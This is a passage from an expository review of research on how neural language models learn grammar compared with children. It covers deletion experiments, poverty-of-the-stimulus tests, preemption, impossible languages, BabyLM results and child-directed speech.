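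Deleting text could also harm a model by giving it less to learn from, so researchers compare it with a model whose training text had the same amount of other text removed. Each comparison requires training several new models, so researchers keep them small. The transformers trained from scratch for the experiments below have at most about 350 million weights.

### Deleting every example

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used this construction to test generalisation. They trained 12-layer transformers on about 100 million words of text, which included 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of utterances. For some models, they replaced every example with the same amount of other text.

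The test used 2,027 new sentences that people had rated as acceptable. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, which for this example would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing on each comparison would succeed (½)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. Rare words make any phrase less probable, so the score corrects for word frequency:

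score = (1/n) log [P(phrase | preceding words) / P₀(phrase)]

Here n is the length of the phrase, and P₀ is the probability the phrase would have if each word occurred independently at its usual rate.

| Training text | Accuracy on "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | about 70% |
| Every example deleted | 47% |
| Every example reordered as "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |

Models trained without the construction still scored far above chance. The third group scored only 37% on "five beautiful a days", the order they had been trained on, which was worse than they did on an order missing from their training text. The search for examples could have missed a few, but replacing 300 of the examples with a scrambled order hardly changed the results, so a few hundred missed examples probably don't matter.

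To find out which sentences had taught the models, Misra and Mahowald deleted related patterns as well. Phrases such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time" treat a plural quantity as a single unit. Models trained without these phrases gave unseen examples of the construction a 36.5% lower probability on average, and deleting a larger amount of random text did less harm. Deleting phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect. Removing the related patterns had much less effect on models whose training text also included examples of the construction itself. Those models generalised better when the examples contained a wide variety of adjectives and nouns.

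The models' preference for "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful" came partly from neighbouring words. In this collection, adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals did. When Misra and Mahowald equalised the two frequencies, the scores of models trained without examples of the construction fell substantially. Neighbouring words can't fully explain the preference, though, because models that counted sequences of up to four words scored 0% even when trained on the unaltered text. Like people, the transformers also disfavoured "a blue five pencils", whether or not their training text included the construction.

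In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) deleted something much more common from the training text. In "these two fluffy dogs", "fluffy" describes the dogs, "two" counts the fluffy dogs, and "these" picks out the group. The word order follows the order in which the meanings combine, as it does in 472 of 576 sampled languages. People also favour such orders in invented languages, even when they have learned only phrases with one modifier.

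The researchers reproduced this situation with 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Wherever a noun had two or more of these kinds of modifier, they replaced the sentence with several versions that each kept only one, so "these two dogs" became "these dogs" and "two dogs". They then trained models of three sizes and tested them on 150 pairs of sentences, one with the modifiers in the usual order and the other with the order reversed.

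| Model size | Usual order preferred | "These two dogs" type only |
|---|---|---|
| 52 million weights | 76.0% | 94% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% |

Word association is one proposed source of the human preference. Adjectives have the highest average PMI with their nouns in this text (3.24), followed by numerals (2.59) and demonstratives such as "these" (0.82). A learner that placed the most strongly associated words closest to the noun would therefore get the order right. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used PMI to predict the models' choice for each test item, the predictions were right only 52% to 54% of the time.

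A stronger alternative explanation is that the model learned to treat "these" like "the". The researchers didn't count "the" as a modifier, so phrases such as "the two dogs" remained in the training text. The model could then put "these" first without representing how the meanings combine. That would still be generalisation, but from one class of words to a similar one. It wouldn't explain why the model's preference was weakest for demonstratives with adjectives, the combination for which people's preference is typically strongest.

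### Two rules that fit the same questions

Deleting examples leaves indirect evidence for the correct rule in the text. A harder test uses training questions that fit both rules from the classic poverty-of-the-stimulus example: moving the first auxiliary, and moving the main clause's auxiliary (the structural rule). These examples follow a widely used artificial data set:

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
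|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The rules produce different questions only for the third statement, which has a relative clause after its subject. The first word of a network's question shows which rule it is following. Researchers train networks on questions of the first two types and test them on the third.

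McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave this test to recurrent networks with a vocabulary of 75 words. One part of each network processed a statement and another part produced the question. The researchers varied the type of recurrent unit, including the LSTM and the GRU, a similar gated unit. They also varied whether the second part could access the statement again while producing the question, and whether this access was based on position alone or on content as well. The table gives the median share, over 100 random starting points, of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary.

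| Recurrent unit | Can't look back | Looks by position | Looks by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed to learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Details with no obvious connection to grammar changed which rule a network learned. A GRU's stored values stay between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's can grow beyond that range, which makes counting words easier. Limiting the LSTM's values in the same way raised its score from 5% to 43%. Scores for simple networks with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%, depending on their random starting weights and the random order of the examples.

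McCoy and colleagues added a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present, in which a network could make each verb agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. Only networks built around the correct syntax tree of each sentence followed the structural rule in both tasks. The researchers concluded that human-like generalisation may require built-in tree structure, at least for a learner trained only on text.

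Early experiments with transformers gave similar results. In 2023, however, Murty and colleagues reported that transformers could learn the structural rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, attributed the difference in results to the training objective. The earlier networks were trained only to produce the question, while Murty's were trained to predict every word of the statement and the question, as a language model does.

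Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives using small transformers (18 million weights for most tasks) and 100,000 training examples. Models trained on each objective scored nearly perfectly on familiar sentence types. On the new type of question, those trained on language modelling averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. No other objective averaged more than 60%, even when the researchers varied the size of the networks. Only language modelling gave consistently high scores across all five tasks, which included forming questions in German and changing active sentences to passive ones. A GRU trained on language modelling also learned the structural rule for English questions, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

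The language model learned both the correct, structural rule and the wrong one. Partway through training, when it was right on only 30% of the new questions, Ahuja and colleagues searched for subsets of its attention heads that followed each rule. They found one subset that got all the new questions right and another that got them all wrong but handled the familiar ones perfectly. Both kinds of subset remained to the end of training. When the researchers added to the training text 10,000 examples that fitted only the structural rule, they could no longer find a subset that followed the wrong one.

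### Why predicting whole sentences favours the structural rule

"Move the first auxiliary" looks like the simpler rule, so it is surprising that language models come to prefer the other one. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the structural rule is simpler for a learner that has to predict every word. They tested this idea on subject-verb agreement by comparing complete grammars with Bayes' rule:

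P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second is higher for grammars with fewer hidden symbols and rules. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The training text contained 120 sentence types (sequences of word classes), all consistent with both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun".

| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total | Total with only 12 sentence types |
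|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, agreement with the subject | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Word by word, agreement with the nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of every sentence type | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word class can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

For the larger set, with 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar gives the best total. It needs only 38 rules, compared with 63 for the word-by-word grammar, because it can use the same noun-phrase rules for subjects and objects. With only 12 sentence types, a grammar that lets anything follow anything does best because the sentences vary too little to justify extra rules. Transformers showed a matching pattern. They chose the verb form that agreed with the subject almost every time when trained on 120 types, but only about half the time when trained on 12.

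This is a correlation across two data sets, and the researchers wrote the main grammars by hand. It also doesn't show that the transformers contain such a grammar. For example, the rule "agree with the first noun" would have given perfect scores for the main verb. But that rule gets every verb right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did substantially better.

The question experiment can also be interpreted another way. In half the training examples, the networks had to copy a statement, and some of these statements had a relative clause after the subject. The networks had therefore seen sentences like the test statements, but had never had to turn them into questions. A language model is also trained to predict the words of such statements, which further encourages it to learn how their clauses fit together. The experiment shows that a network can apply structure learned from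 statements to a new kind of question, but not that it would discover that structure without those statements.

Ordinary text gives much weaker results. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, after removing the sentences that directly distinguish the two question rules. The models preferred the correct question in 54% to 56% of pairs. This is slightly above chance, but 5-gram models trained on the same text scored 57% to 61%, so it is poor evidence that the transformers learned a structural rule. Putting the deleted sentences back at their natural rate didn't help. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%. Models may therefore need far more data to develop a preference for structure from natural language than from an artificial one.

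### Learning what not to say

A better rule would prevent a learner from moving the wrong auxiliary, but other errors come from applying a good rule too widely. For example, English allows both "She gave the books to the library" and "She gave the library the books". It also allows "She donated the books to the library", but most speakers reject "She donated the library the books". Neither children nor language models trained on ordinary text get a list of forbidden sentences.

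One explanation is preemption. A learner repeatedly hears "donated the books to the library" in situations where "donated the library the books" would have served equally well, and infers that the second form isn't used. Under a rival explanation, entrenchment, every use of "donate" is evidence against an unfamiliar one, even if their meanings differ.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, compared the two explanations using 120 combinations of verbs and constructions and 14 models with 124 million to 70 billion weights. They measured the gap in average surprisal, in bits per word, between the unusual and the usual form. For verbs like "donate", the gap in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 was 2.41 bits, so the words of the unusual form were, on geometric average, about 5.3 times less probable than those of the usual form. For verbs like "give", which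 allow both forms, the gap was 0.33 bits. Across 80 verbs, the correlation between the gaps and people's judgements was 0.79.

Guo and colleagues then matched 20 verbs that had one dominant rival form with 20 equally common verbs that had none. Entrenchment predicts similar gaps for the two groups, but Llama 2's gap was 2.36 bits for the verbs with a dominant rival and 0.91 bits for the verbs without one. This favours preemption, though verbs with similar restrictions also tend to have similar meanings, and the model might have learned the restrictions from the meanings.

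To test for causation, the researchers further trained GPT-2 (124 million weights) on 5,000 sentences per condition, changing how often ten verbs appeared in each form.

| Further training text | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Three times as much of the usual form | +0.73 bits |
| Both forms equally common | −0.43 bits |
| Three times as much of the unusual form | −0.29 bits |

Strengthening the usual form had a larger effect than strengthening the unusual one. Guo and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that an established form suppresses the competing one. They acknowledge that GPT-2 may already have favoured the usual form after its original training, in which case the new text reinforced that preference in one condition and worked against it in the other. Because the experiment adjusts a trained model, it also can't show how the preference first arose.

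Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. They trained models with 115 million weights from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They studied six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "sleep". Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby" instead of the usual "Mom made the baby laugh".

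For each verb, Wang and colleagues removed sentences like "made the baby laugh" from the training text of one set of models. For a second set, they removed the same number of other sentences containing the verb. If the usual form suppresses the wrong one ("laughed the baby"), removing the usual form should make the wrong one more probable. For most of the verbs, the wrong form became less probable.

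They also object to measuring a gap between two forms, as Guo and colleagues did. These invented figures for prediction loss show the problem (the researchers reduced all verbs to their basic form):

| Training text | "Tommy laugh Mary" | "Tommy make Mary laugh" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form kept | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Usual form deleted | 6.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 |

The gap between the usual form and the wrong form narrows, as preemption predicts, but only because the usual form has become less probable. The wrong form has also become less probable, whereas preemption predicts that it should become more probable.

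Wang and colleagues suggest that their models treated the two forms as related instead of competing. Verbs such as "boil" allow both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so evidence for one form could raise the probability of the other. Training records support this, since a model's losses on the two forms usually rose or fell together after it processed a sentence containing a phrase like "made me laugh". When the researchers deleted all 7,452 sentences of this kind, across all verbs, they did find a weak effect in the direction of preemption.

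The deletions for single verbs were very small (99 sentences for "laugh" and 15 for "smile"), so larger models or more text might produce a different result. In both studies, however, models came to disfavour certain forms without being told to avoid them. Even before any deletions, the models trained on conversations assigned a higher probability to "Tommy made Mary laugh" than to "Tommy laughed Mary". It is still unclear how they learn this preference.

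### Languages that no human could learn

A learner that could acquire any pattern would do little to explain why human languages have the patterns they do. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that language models are such learners, calling them "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language here is one that no child could acquire as a native language. Linguists have no agreed definition of which languages are impossible, but rules that depend on counting words are a common example, because human grammars work with phrases.

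Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim with GPT-2 small. They created a range of artificial languages by altering every sentence in the 100-million-word collection that Misra and Mahowald also used, then trained five models on each language.

| Change to English | Result compared with the unaltered or nearly unaltered version |
|---|---|
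| Words shuffled at random | Highest perplexity of all |
| Words shuffled in a fixed way for each sentence length | High perplexity, but below random shuffling |
| Words shuffled within groups of 3, 5 or 10 | Perplexity rises with the size of the group |
| All or part of the sentence reversed | Slightly higher perplexity |
| Verb's number marked four words after the verb | Minimal difference in perplexity, but markers harder to predict |

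In every family of languages, the models learned the version closest to English best. This contradicts the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, at least for this model and these languages.

Random shuffling is a weaker test of GPT-2's biases than the fixed shuffles, because it makes text harder for any learner to predict. Six different words can appear in 720 orders, so choosing an order at random adds up to log₂ 720 = 9.5 bits of uncertainty, or about 1.6 bits per word. Even a perfect learner could therefore have a perplexity three times as high as on ordinary English. The fixed shuffles can be undone, so a perfect learner would predict the shuffled text as well as English, and GPT-2's difficulty with it reflects the model's own biases.

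The counting languages are closest to the rules linguists debate. In the version most like English, a marker for a plural verb comes right after the verb, as in "They clean PLURAL his very messy bookshelf". In the counting version, it comes four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf PLURAL". GPT-2 learned the counting rule, but predicted the marker less accurately than in the English-like version. It used a similar mechanism in both. When Kallini and colleagues swapped activations between singular and plural subjects, they found that information about number moved from the subject to the last word before the marker. In the English-like version, the swap changed the marker almost every time after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than in the other versions.

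The two languages in this test differ in distance as well as in counting. The marker is next to the verb in one and four words away in the other, so the second might be harder to learn just because of the distance. A fairer control would place the marker at the end of the verb phrase. In the example above, the counting rule puts it in the same place. The two rules place the marker differently only when the object is longer or shorter, and the experiment never compares them. It therefore shows that GPT-2 learns relations between nearby words more easily, but not that it learns rules based on phrases more easily than rules based on counting.

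Kallini and colleagues think the relevant bias is towards information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. Human languages have this tendency too, perhaps because people also process sentences word by word. The models differ from people in other ways. For example, they counted tokens more easily than words, although people are unlikely to use tokens as basic units. The study tests one architecture and alters only English text, and whether the pattern holds for other languages is disputed.

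This evidence contradicts the absolute form of Chomsky's claim but is consistent with a more modest version. GPT-2 learned a counting rule that supposedly no human language uses, so whatever keeps such rules out of human languages doesn't prevent GPT-2 from learning them.

### Consequences for the poverty of the stimulus

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument has several versions, and these experiments affect them differently. The strongest version says that no learner could acquire structural rules from text without knowledge specific to language. The small transformers trained by Ahuja and colleagues are a counterexample. Some of them followed the structural rule every time, even though nothing in their design refers to phrases or auxiliaries. Their training text was artificial, but a claim about all possible learners must hold for artificial text too.

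Another version of the argument infers that knowledge is inborn when children hear no direct examples of a construction. Misra and Mahowald's result undermines this inference, because much of a construction can be learned from related phrases. The frequency of a construction in speech to children is therefore not enough to show that they have too little evidence to learn it. Defenders of the argument would also need to show that indirect evidence is missing, which is much harder.

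The claim about reliability has better support. Nearly all children settle on the structural question rule, but language models with the same design and training data didn't always learn it. The transformers that Yang and colleagues trained on realistic text, in amounts close to a child's experience, barely beat chance. The researchers also gave models three kinds of bias: practice on nested brackets, attention guided by syntax trees, and an early focus on nearby words. These improved the models' general grammar but didn't consistently help with the constructions at the centre of the argument.

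None of the experiments shows that a learner can do without biases, because language models have many of their own. They prefer relations between nearby words and, when they predict whole sentences, tend towards grammars that reuse phrases. McCoy and colleagues' results show that such biases can easily change with the type of network. The dispute is about whether children's biases are specific to language. A model that succeeds with general-purpose biases shows only that language-specific ones aren't always necessary, and children might still have them.

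## Language models compared with children

The success of most language models is weak evidence about how children learn, because the models learn from far more language than children do. They also learn mainly from written text, without seeing anything or talking to anyone. Researchers have tried to narrow all of these differences, starting with the amount of language.

### How many words a child hears

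Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children to estimate how much speech a child hears. Adults spoke about 1,537 words an hour to a typical child. If the child is awake for 12 hours a day, this makes

1,537 × 12 × 30.4 ≈ 561,000 words a month

or about 6.7 million a year. A child would hear about 20 million words by the age of three and 34 million by the age of five. Children differ a great deal, though. A three-year-old one standard deviation below the average has heard about 12 million words, and one the same distance above it has heard about 35 million.

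Other estimates are of the same order. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, and the conversions Salhan gives in *Linguistics in the Age of Language Models* (2025) imply about 11 million. The next table shows how long a child would take, at Frank's rate, to hear as many words as each of several models was trained on. The training set sizes come from Salhan.

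| Training text | Size | Time a child would need |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BabyLM budget | 10 million | 18 months |
| Larger BabyLM budget | 100 million | 15 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 1,200 years |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 9 trillion | 1.3 million years |

Developers usually measure large training sets in tokens, many of which are only parts of words, so the last figure may be too high. Even if we halve it, a child would need more than 600,000 years.

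### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply text that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple Wikipedia articles, but entrants can choose their own. Since 2025, the organisers have also limited how much a model can reread its training text, in effect to ten passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limit was added because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

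The early rounds showed that models could make much better use of limited text. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first winners beat Llama 2 on the competition's tests, although Llama 2 was trained on vastly more text. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in missing words and to predict the next word. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that it scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-2 had scored 81.5% in 2019 after training on about 800 times as much text as the 10-million-word version.

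This comparison favors GPT-BERT for two reasons. The 2024 round did not limit how many times models could reread their training text, and models that fill in missing words can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas a listener has only heard what came before. A model with GPT-2's design, trained on BabyLM's 100 million words, scored 75%. Still, the results suggest that much of GPT-2's training set was unnecessary for learning the grammar that BLiMP tests.

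The third round, in November 2025, received 32 models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives each model an overall score that combines results on language tasks with measures of human-likeness, such as how well the model's surprisal predicts reading times. The table compares the best new model in each track with the organisers' best baseline.

| Track | Best new model | Best baseline |
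|---|---|---|
| Text, 100 million words | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| Text, 10 million words | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| Text and images | 19.9 | 31.1 |
| Interaction with a larger model | 37.6 | 37.3 |

The text baselines included versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, and new models clearly improved on it only with the smaller budget. Two models tied for first place at that budget. One of them, MoEP, scored lower than GPT-BERT on the language tasks but ranked first because of its human-likeness score, especially on a test of whether models learn words in the same order as children. On BLiMP alone, some models in the 100-million-word and interaction tracks performed about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

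Many entrants tried presenting simple text first, as Elman had done with his network in 1991. Bazin and colleagues found that ordering the text by hand has not consistently helped. Changes to the model's design or its training objective have worked better. The fourth round, in 2026, added a track in which models train on a total of 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Why children may need fewer words

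Frank proposed that children need less language because they get better at learning from it. His model treats each word as a bucket and each time a child hears the word as a drop. The child starts to say the word when the bucket is full. More precisely, the odds that a child aged t months says a particular word are

odds = C (t/18)^κ

where C is the odds at 18 months, which depend on the child and the word, and κ (kappa) measures acceleration. Adults talk to children at a fairly steady rate from 8 to 36 months, so age stands in for the number of words heard. If κ is 1, all drops are the same size. If κ is larger, later drops count for more.

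For example, suppose a child has a 5% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. By 24 months, the child has heard a third more language. With κ = 1, the chance rises to only 6.6%. With κ = 11.5, Frank's estimate for his largest English sample, the odds increase by a factor of (24/18)^11.5 ≈ 27, and the chance rises to 59%.

Frank fitted the model to checklists on which parents had marked the words their children said. The data covered 1,841 children learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, each assessed at least three times. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five samples. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse and implied that children would not learn some of the words until they were 21.

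He then trained 180 models with GPT-2's design on transcribed conversations with young children, using 18 amounts of text from half a million to 24 million words. For each word, he measured how steeply surprisal fell as the amount of text increased, in units comparable to κ. The values clustered around 1. When he fitted the data from two of the English samples of children the same way, the typical values were about 8 and 10, so different formulas don't explain the gap between models and children.

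The models' average loss L on these words tells the same story. It closely followed the curve

L = E + B/D^β

where D is the number of training words, E is the lowest loss the model could reach, B is a constant and β is about 0.32. Doubling the text therefore removes about 20% of the avoidable loss (1 − 2^−0.32), whether it goes from one million words to two or from 12 million to 24. The corresponding share for children increased as they grew older.

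Several changes could explain the acceleration. Older children remember more and recognise words faster. They can also use the words and grammar they already know to work out what a new word means. A standard language model doesn't mature, and it is unclear whether ordinary training makes it better at working out new words in a similar way. Large models can learn to use a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but this ability usually appears only after training on far more language than a child encounters.

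The evidence that κ is above 1 is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Parents reported what their children said, so the estimates partly reflect improvements in speaking, whereas Frank's models only predicted words in context. The estimates also depend on counting experience from birth. If speech heard in the first nine months taught children no words, their useful experience would grow by two thirds between 18 and 24 months, and a κ of about 6.5, still far above 1, would produce the same change.

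The explanation of the data gap is more tentative, and Frank describes acceleration as a candidate. He compared growth curves without changing how children learn, so he can't separate the effects of growing up from those of hearing more language.

### Speech to children

Adults also talk differently to young children. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of this speech in which sentences averaged fewer than five words, compared with 20 in Wikipedia. If child-directed speech makes language easier to learn, models should learn more from it than from the same amount of other text.

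The evidence is mixed on whether models learn grammar better from speech than from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues cite one comparison in which models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. But Yang and colleagues found that the models they trained on mostly transcribed speech did better than those they trained on Wikipedia.

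Padovani and colleagues studied verb meaning. They trained models with GPT-2's design on four collections of the same size: speech to children, conversation between adults, mixed British writing and Wikipedia. They tested whether a model scored a real sentence, such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool", higher than the same sentence with a different verb, such as "try" in place of "sit". They also trained models on altered text to find out what the models were learning from.

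After training on speech to children, the models got 92.9% of the pairs right. Shuffling the words within each training sentence lowered their accuracy by 13 percentage points. The drop was about the same for adult conversation and one to three points larger for the written collections. Speech to children therefore seems to have no advantage over other conversation in this respect.

Replacing the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around the verbs with random ones harmed the models' learning of verb meanings less than shuffling did in all four collections. Padovani and colleagues conclude that the models learn these meanings more from sentence structure than from the words around the verbs. But the replacements changed only about 10% of the words in speech to children, whereas shuffling disrupted whole sentences, so the two changes are hard to compare.

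The models learned to choose suitable verbs before they learned subject-verb agreement. After one pass through the speech to children, they got nearly 80% of the verb pairs right but less than 60% of the agreement pairs. Accuracy on agreement caught up sooner in models trained on written text.

This order may reflect the choice of tests. A model trained on shuffled sentences could still get about 80% of the verb pairs right, which means that much of the verb test requires only knowing which words occur together. The agreement test includes long-distance cases, such as verbs separated from their subjects by a relative clause. The result fits the general finding that models learn common, local patterns first, but it doesn't establish that they learn all meaning before all syntax.

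### Feedback from caregivers

Parents rarely correct children's grammar explicitly, but other reactions, such as a puzzled "What?", could still suggest to a child that something went wrong. In recordings of families, the same child receives many kinds of reaction, so researchers can't easily isolate the effect of any one kind.

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used language models to study each kind of caregiver reaction separately. They first trained small models to predict words in speech to children. For each kind of reaction, they then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict from a child's utterance how the caregiver would respond. Finally, they had the language models generate utterances and used reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded ones more likely. The table shows the percentage-point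 change in the share of grammatical utterances for two amounts of initial training text.

| Rewarded reaction | Example | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure | "Mommy eats too" after "I eat" | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking for clarification | no "What?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging the utterance | "Okay" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Staying close to the child's meaning | | −9.2 | −6.1 |
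| Showing positive emotion | "That's amazing!" | −3.8 | −3.1 |

The effect of acknowledgements was not statistically significant. Reusing structure probably helps because adults are more likely to repeat a well-formed pattern than a faulty one, even when they aren't trying to teach. Staying close to the child's meaning may do harm because adults often rephrase a faulty sentence while keeping its meaning. The reward model would then favour the faulty sentence.

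None of these rewards reliably improved accuracy on BLiMP or on a similar test that uses a child's vocabulary. An artificial reward that directly penalised errors did, so the training method was able to raise accuracy. The caregivers' reactions apparently changed what the models tended to say without giving them grammatical knowledge that carried over to the tests' minimal pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that the tests overlap only partly with the errors children make, so the models may have learned something the tests miss.

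### Images

Children can also see much of what people talk about. To imitate this, BabyLM has paired text with images since its second round, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). No competition entry in the image-text track has beaten the organisers' baselines, which scored lower than text-only models in 2025. However, one paper at the 2025 workshop beat the baselines by varying how much the image contributed to each word.

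These results are weak evidence about how much seeing helps language learning. Half the words in the organisers' image collection come from descriptions of images, which are unlike the everyday conversation a child hears. The entrants also had to use image representations computed in advance, and Charpentier and colleagues accept that this may have limited the models' performance.

### Order of learning and kinds of error

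A good model of how children learn should also learn in a similar order and make similar mistakes. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, list several patterns it would have to reproduce. Children learning English say things like "He eat cookies" for years, but children learning Spanish rarely make the equivalent mistake. Children learning Italian or Mandarin use subjects as adults do by about age two, while those learning English leave out too many until about four. Children also apply rules too widely, as in "foots" and "goed".

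The third BabyLM round tested a related ability with invented verbs. People had chosen past tenses for verbs such as "veed" from options including "veeded" and "vode", and the organisers measured how well the models' probabilities matched those choices. BLiMP scores rose throughout training, but the match on invented verbs stayed the same for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve. At Frank's rate, a child would take more than seven years to hear 50 million words.

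This delay doesn't necessarily make the models unlike children, who also find invented words difficult. Children master the English plural by about age two but can't reliably produce "wugs" from "wug" in an experiment until they start school. Young children also can't reliably judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so there are no children's scores on minimal pairs to compare with a model's. For these reasons, Vázquez Martínez and Yang measured what children say without prompting.

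They studied "the" and "a", which English-speaking children use almost without error from the beginning. A child could do this by memorising phrases such as "the bathroom" and "a bath". To test this, researchers take all the nouns a child uses with either word and calculate the share used with both. This share, called overlap, is usually only 20% to 40%, which some psychologists have taken as evidence of memorisation.

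But a speaker who combines the words freely would also have a low overlap. Nouns tend to have a favourite partner, which accounts for about 82% of their uses on average. If a noun occurs n times and each choice is independent, the probability that it appears with both words is

1 − 0.82ⁿ − 0.18ⁿ

If a child combines "a" and "the" freely with nouns, the chance that a noun appears with both is 0 for a noun used once, 30% for one used twice and 63% for one used five times. Most nouns in a recording are rare, so the expected overlap, the share of nouns that appear with both words, is small. Vázquez Martínez and Yang used a more complete version of this calculation to test 12 English children aged two to three. The children's average overlap was 0.251, compared with 0.242 expected under free combination.

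The second test concerns when to use "a" and when to use "the". If a mother says "I'll make you a gate", her child might keep the "a" and answer "Found a gate". But if she asks "Have you ever had an itch?", the child might switch to "the" and say "That's the itch over there". Vázquez Martínez and Yang counted how often speakers switched between the two words when repeating a noun the previous speaker had just used.

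They then gave 45 language models the same conversations and recorded the probabilities of "the" and "a" wherever a child had used one of them. They calculated the expected values for each model from these probabilities.

| Speaker or model | Overlap | Overlap predicted by free combination | Changes between "the" and "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.251 | 0.242 | 22.6% |
| Their caregivers | 0.301 | 0.320 | 20.0% |
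| LTG-BERT, 100 million words | 0.314 | 0.287 | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, 30 billion words | 0.323 | 0.292 | 23.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.349 | 0.305 | 25.2% |

Adults talking to each other changed the word 21.5% of the time. Thirty models passed the overlap test, although four models always predicted the same word. Only LTG-BERT and RoBERTa-base passed both tests. Some models trained on about 10 million words, comparable to what these children had heard, combined both words freely with nouns but changed between them about 43% of the time. They seemed to have learned that both words can go before a noun, but not when to use each one.

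The pass-or-fail results exaggerate the differences between the larger models. A model passed if its results did not differ significantly from the benchmark, and with only 12 children, a small shift in the results can decide whether a model passes. GPT-2 failed although it changed the word only slightly more often than RoBERTa-base. It also failed the overlap test because it combined the words too freely, which is the opposite of memorising phrases.

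The task also put the models at a disadvantage. The child could see the gate and knew which one was meant, while the model had only the transcript. An uncertain model spreads its probability between the two words, which pushes its rate of change towards 50%. But many of the models had probably trained on these conversations, which should have helped them. The gap between 43% and 23% is large, but it may reflect the models' lack of information about the scene as well as gaps in their knowledge of English.

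### Language models as theories of human learning

Researchers draw very different conclusions from these comparisons. According to Salhan, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi claimed in 2023 that large language models are good theories of human cognition. The best argument for this view is that the first systems to produce fluent language learned from text, without built-in rules of grammar. For decades, many linguists had held that grammar requires built-in rules and symbols, and engineers had tried to build language technology on those principles.

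Futrell and Mahowald (2025) note in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that as late as 2015, generative linguists denied in a review that purely statistical methods could distinguish a question such as "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from a similar but ungrammatical one. Later neural networks learned a good deal about displaced words such as "how many cars," which is the object of "fixed" but comes at the start of the question.

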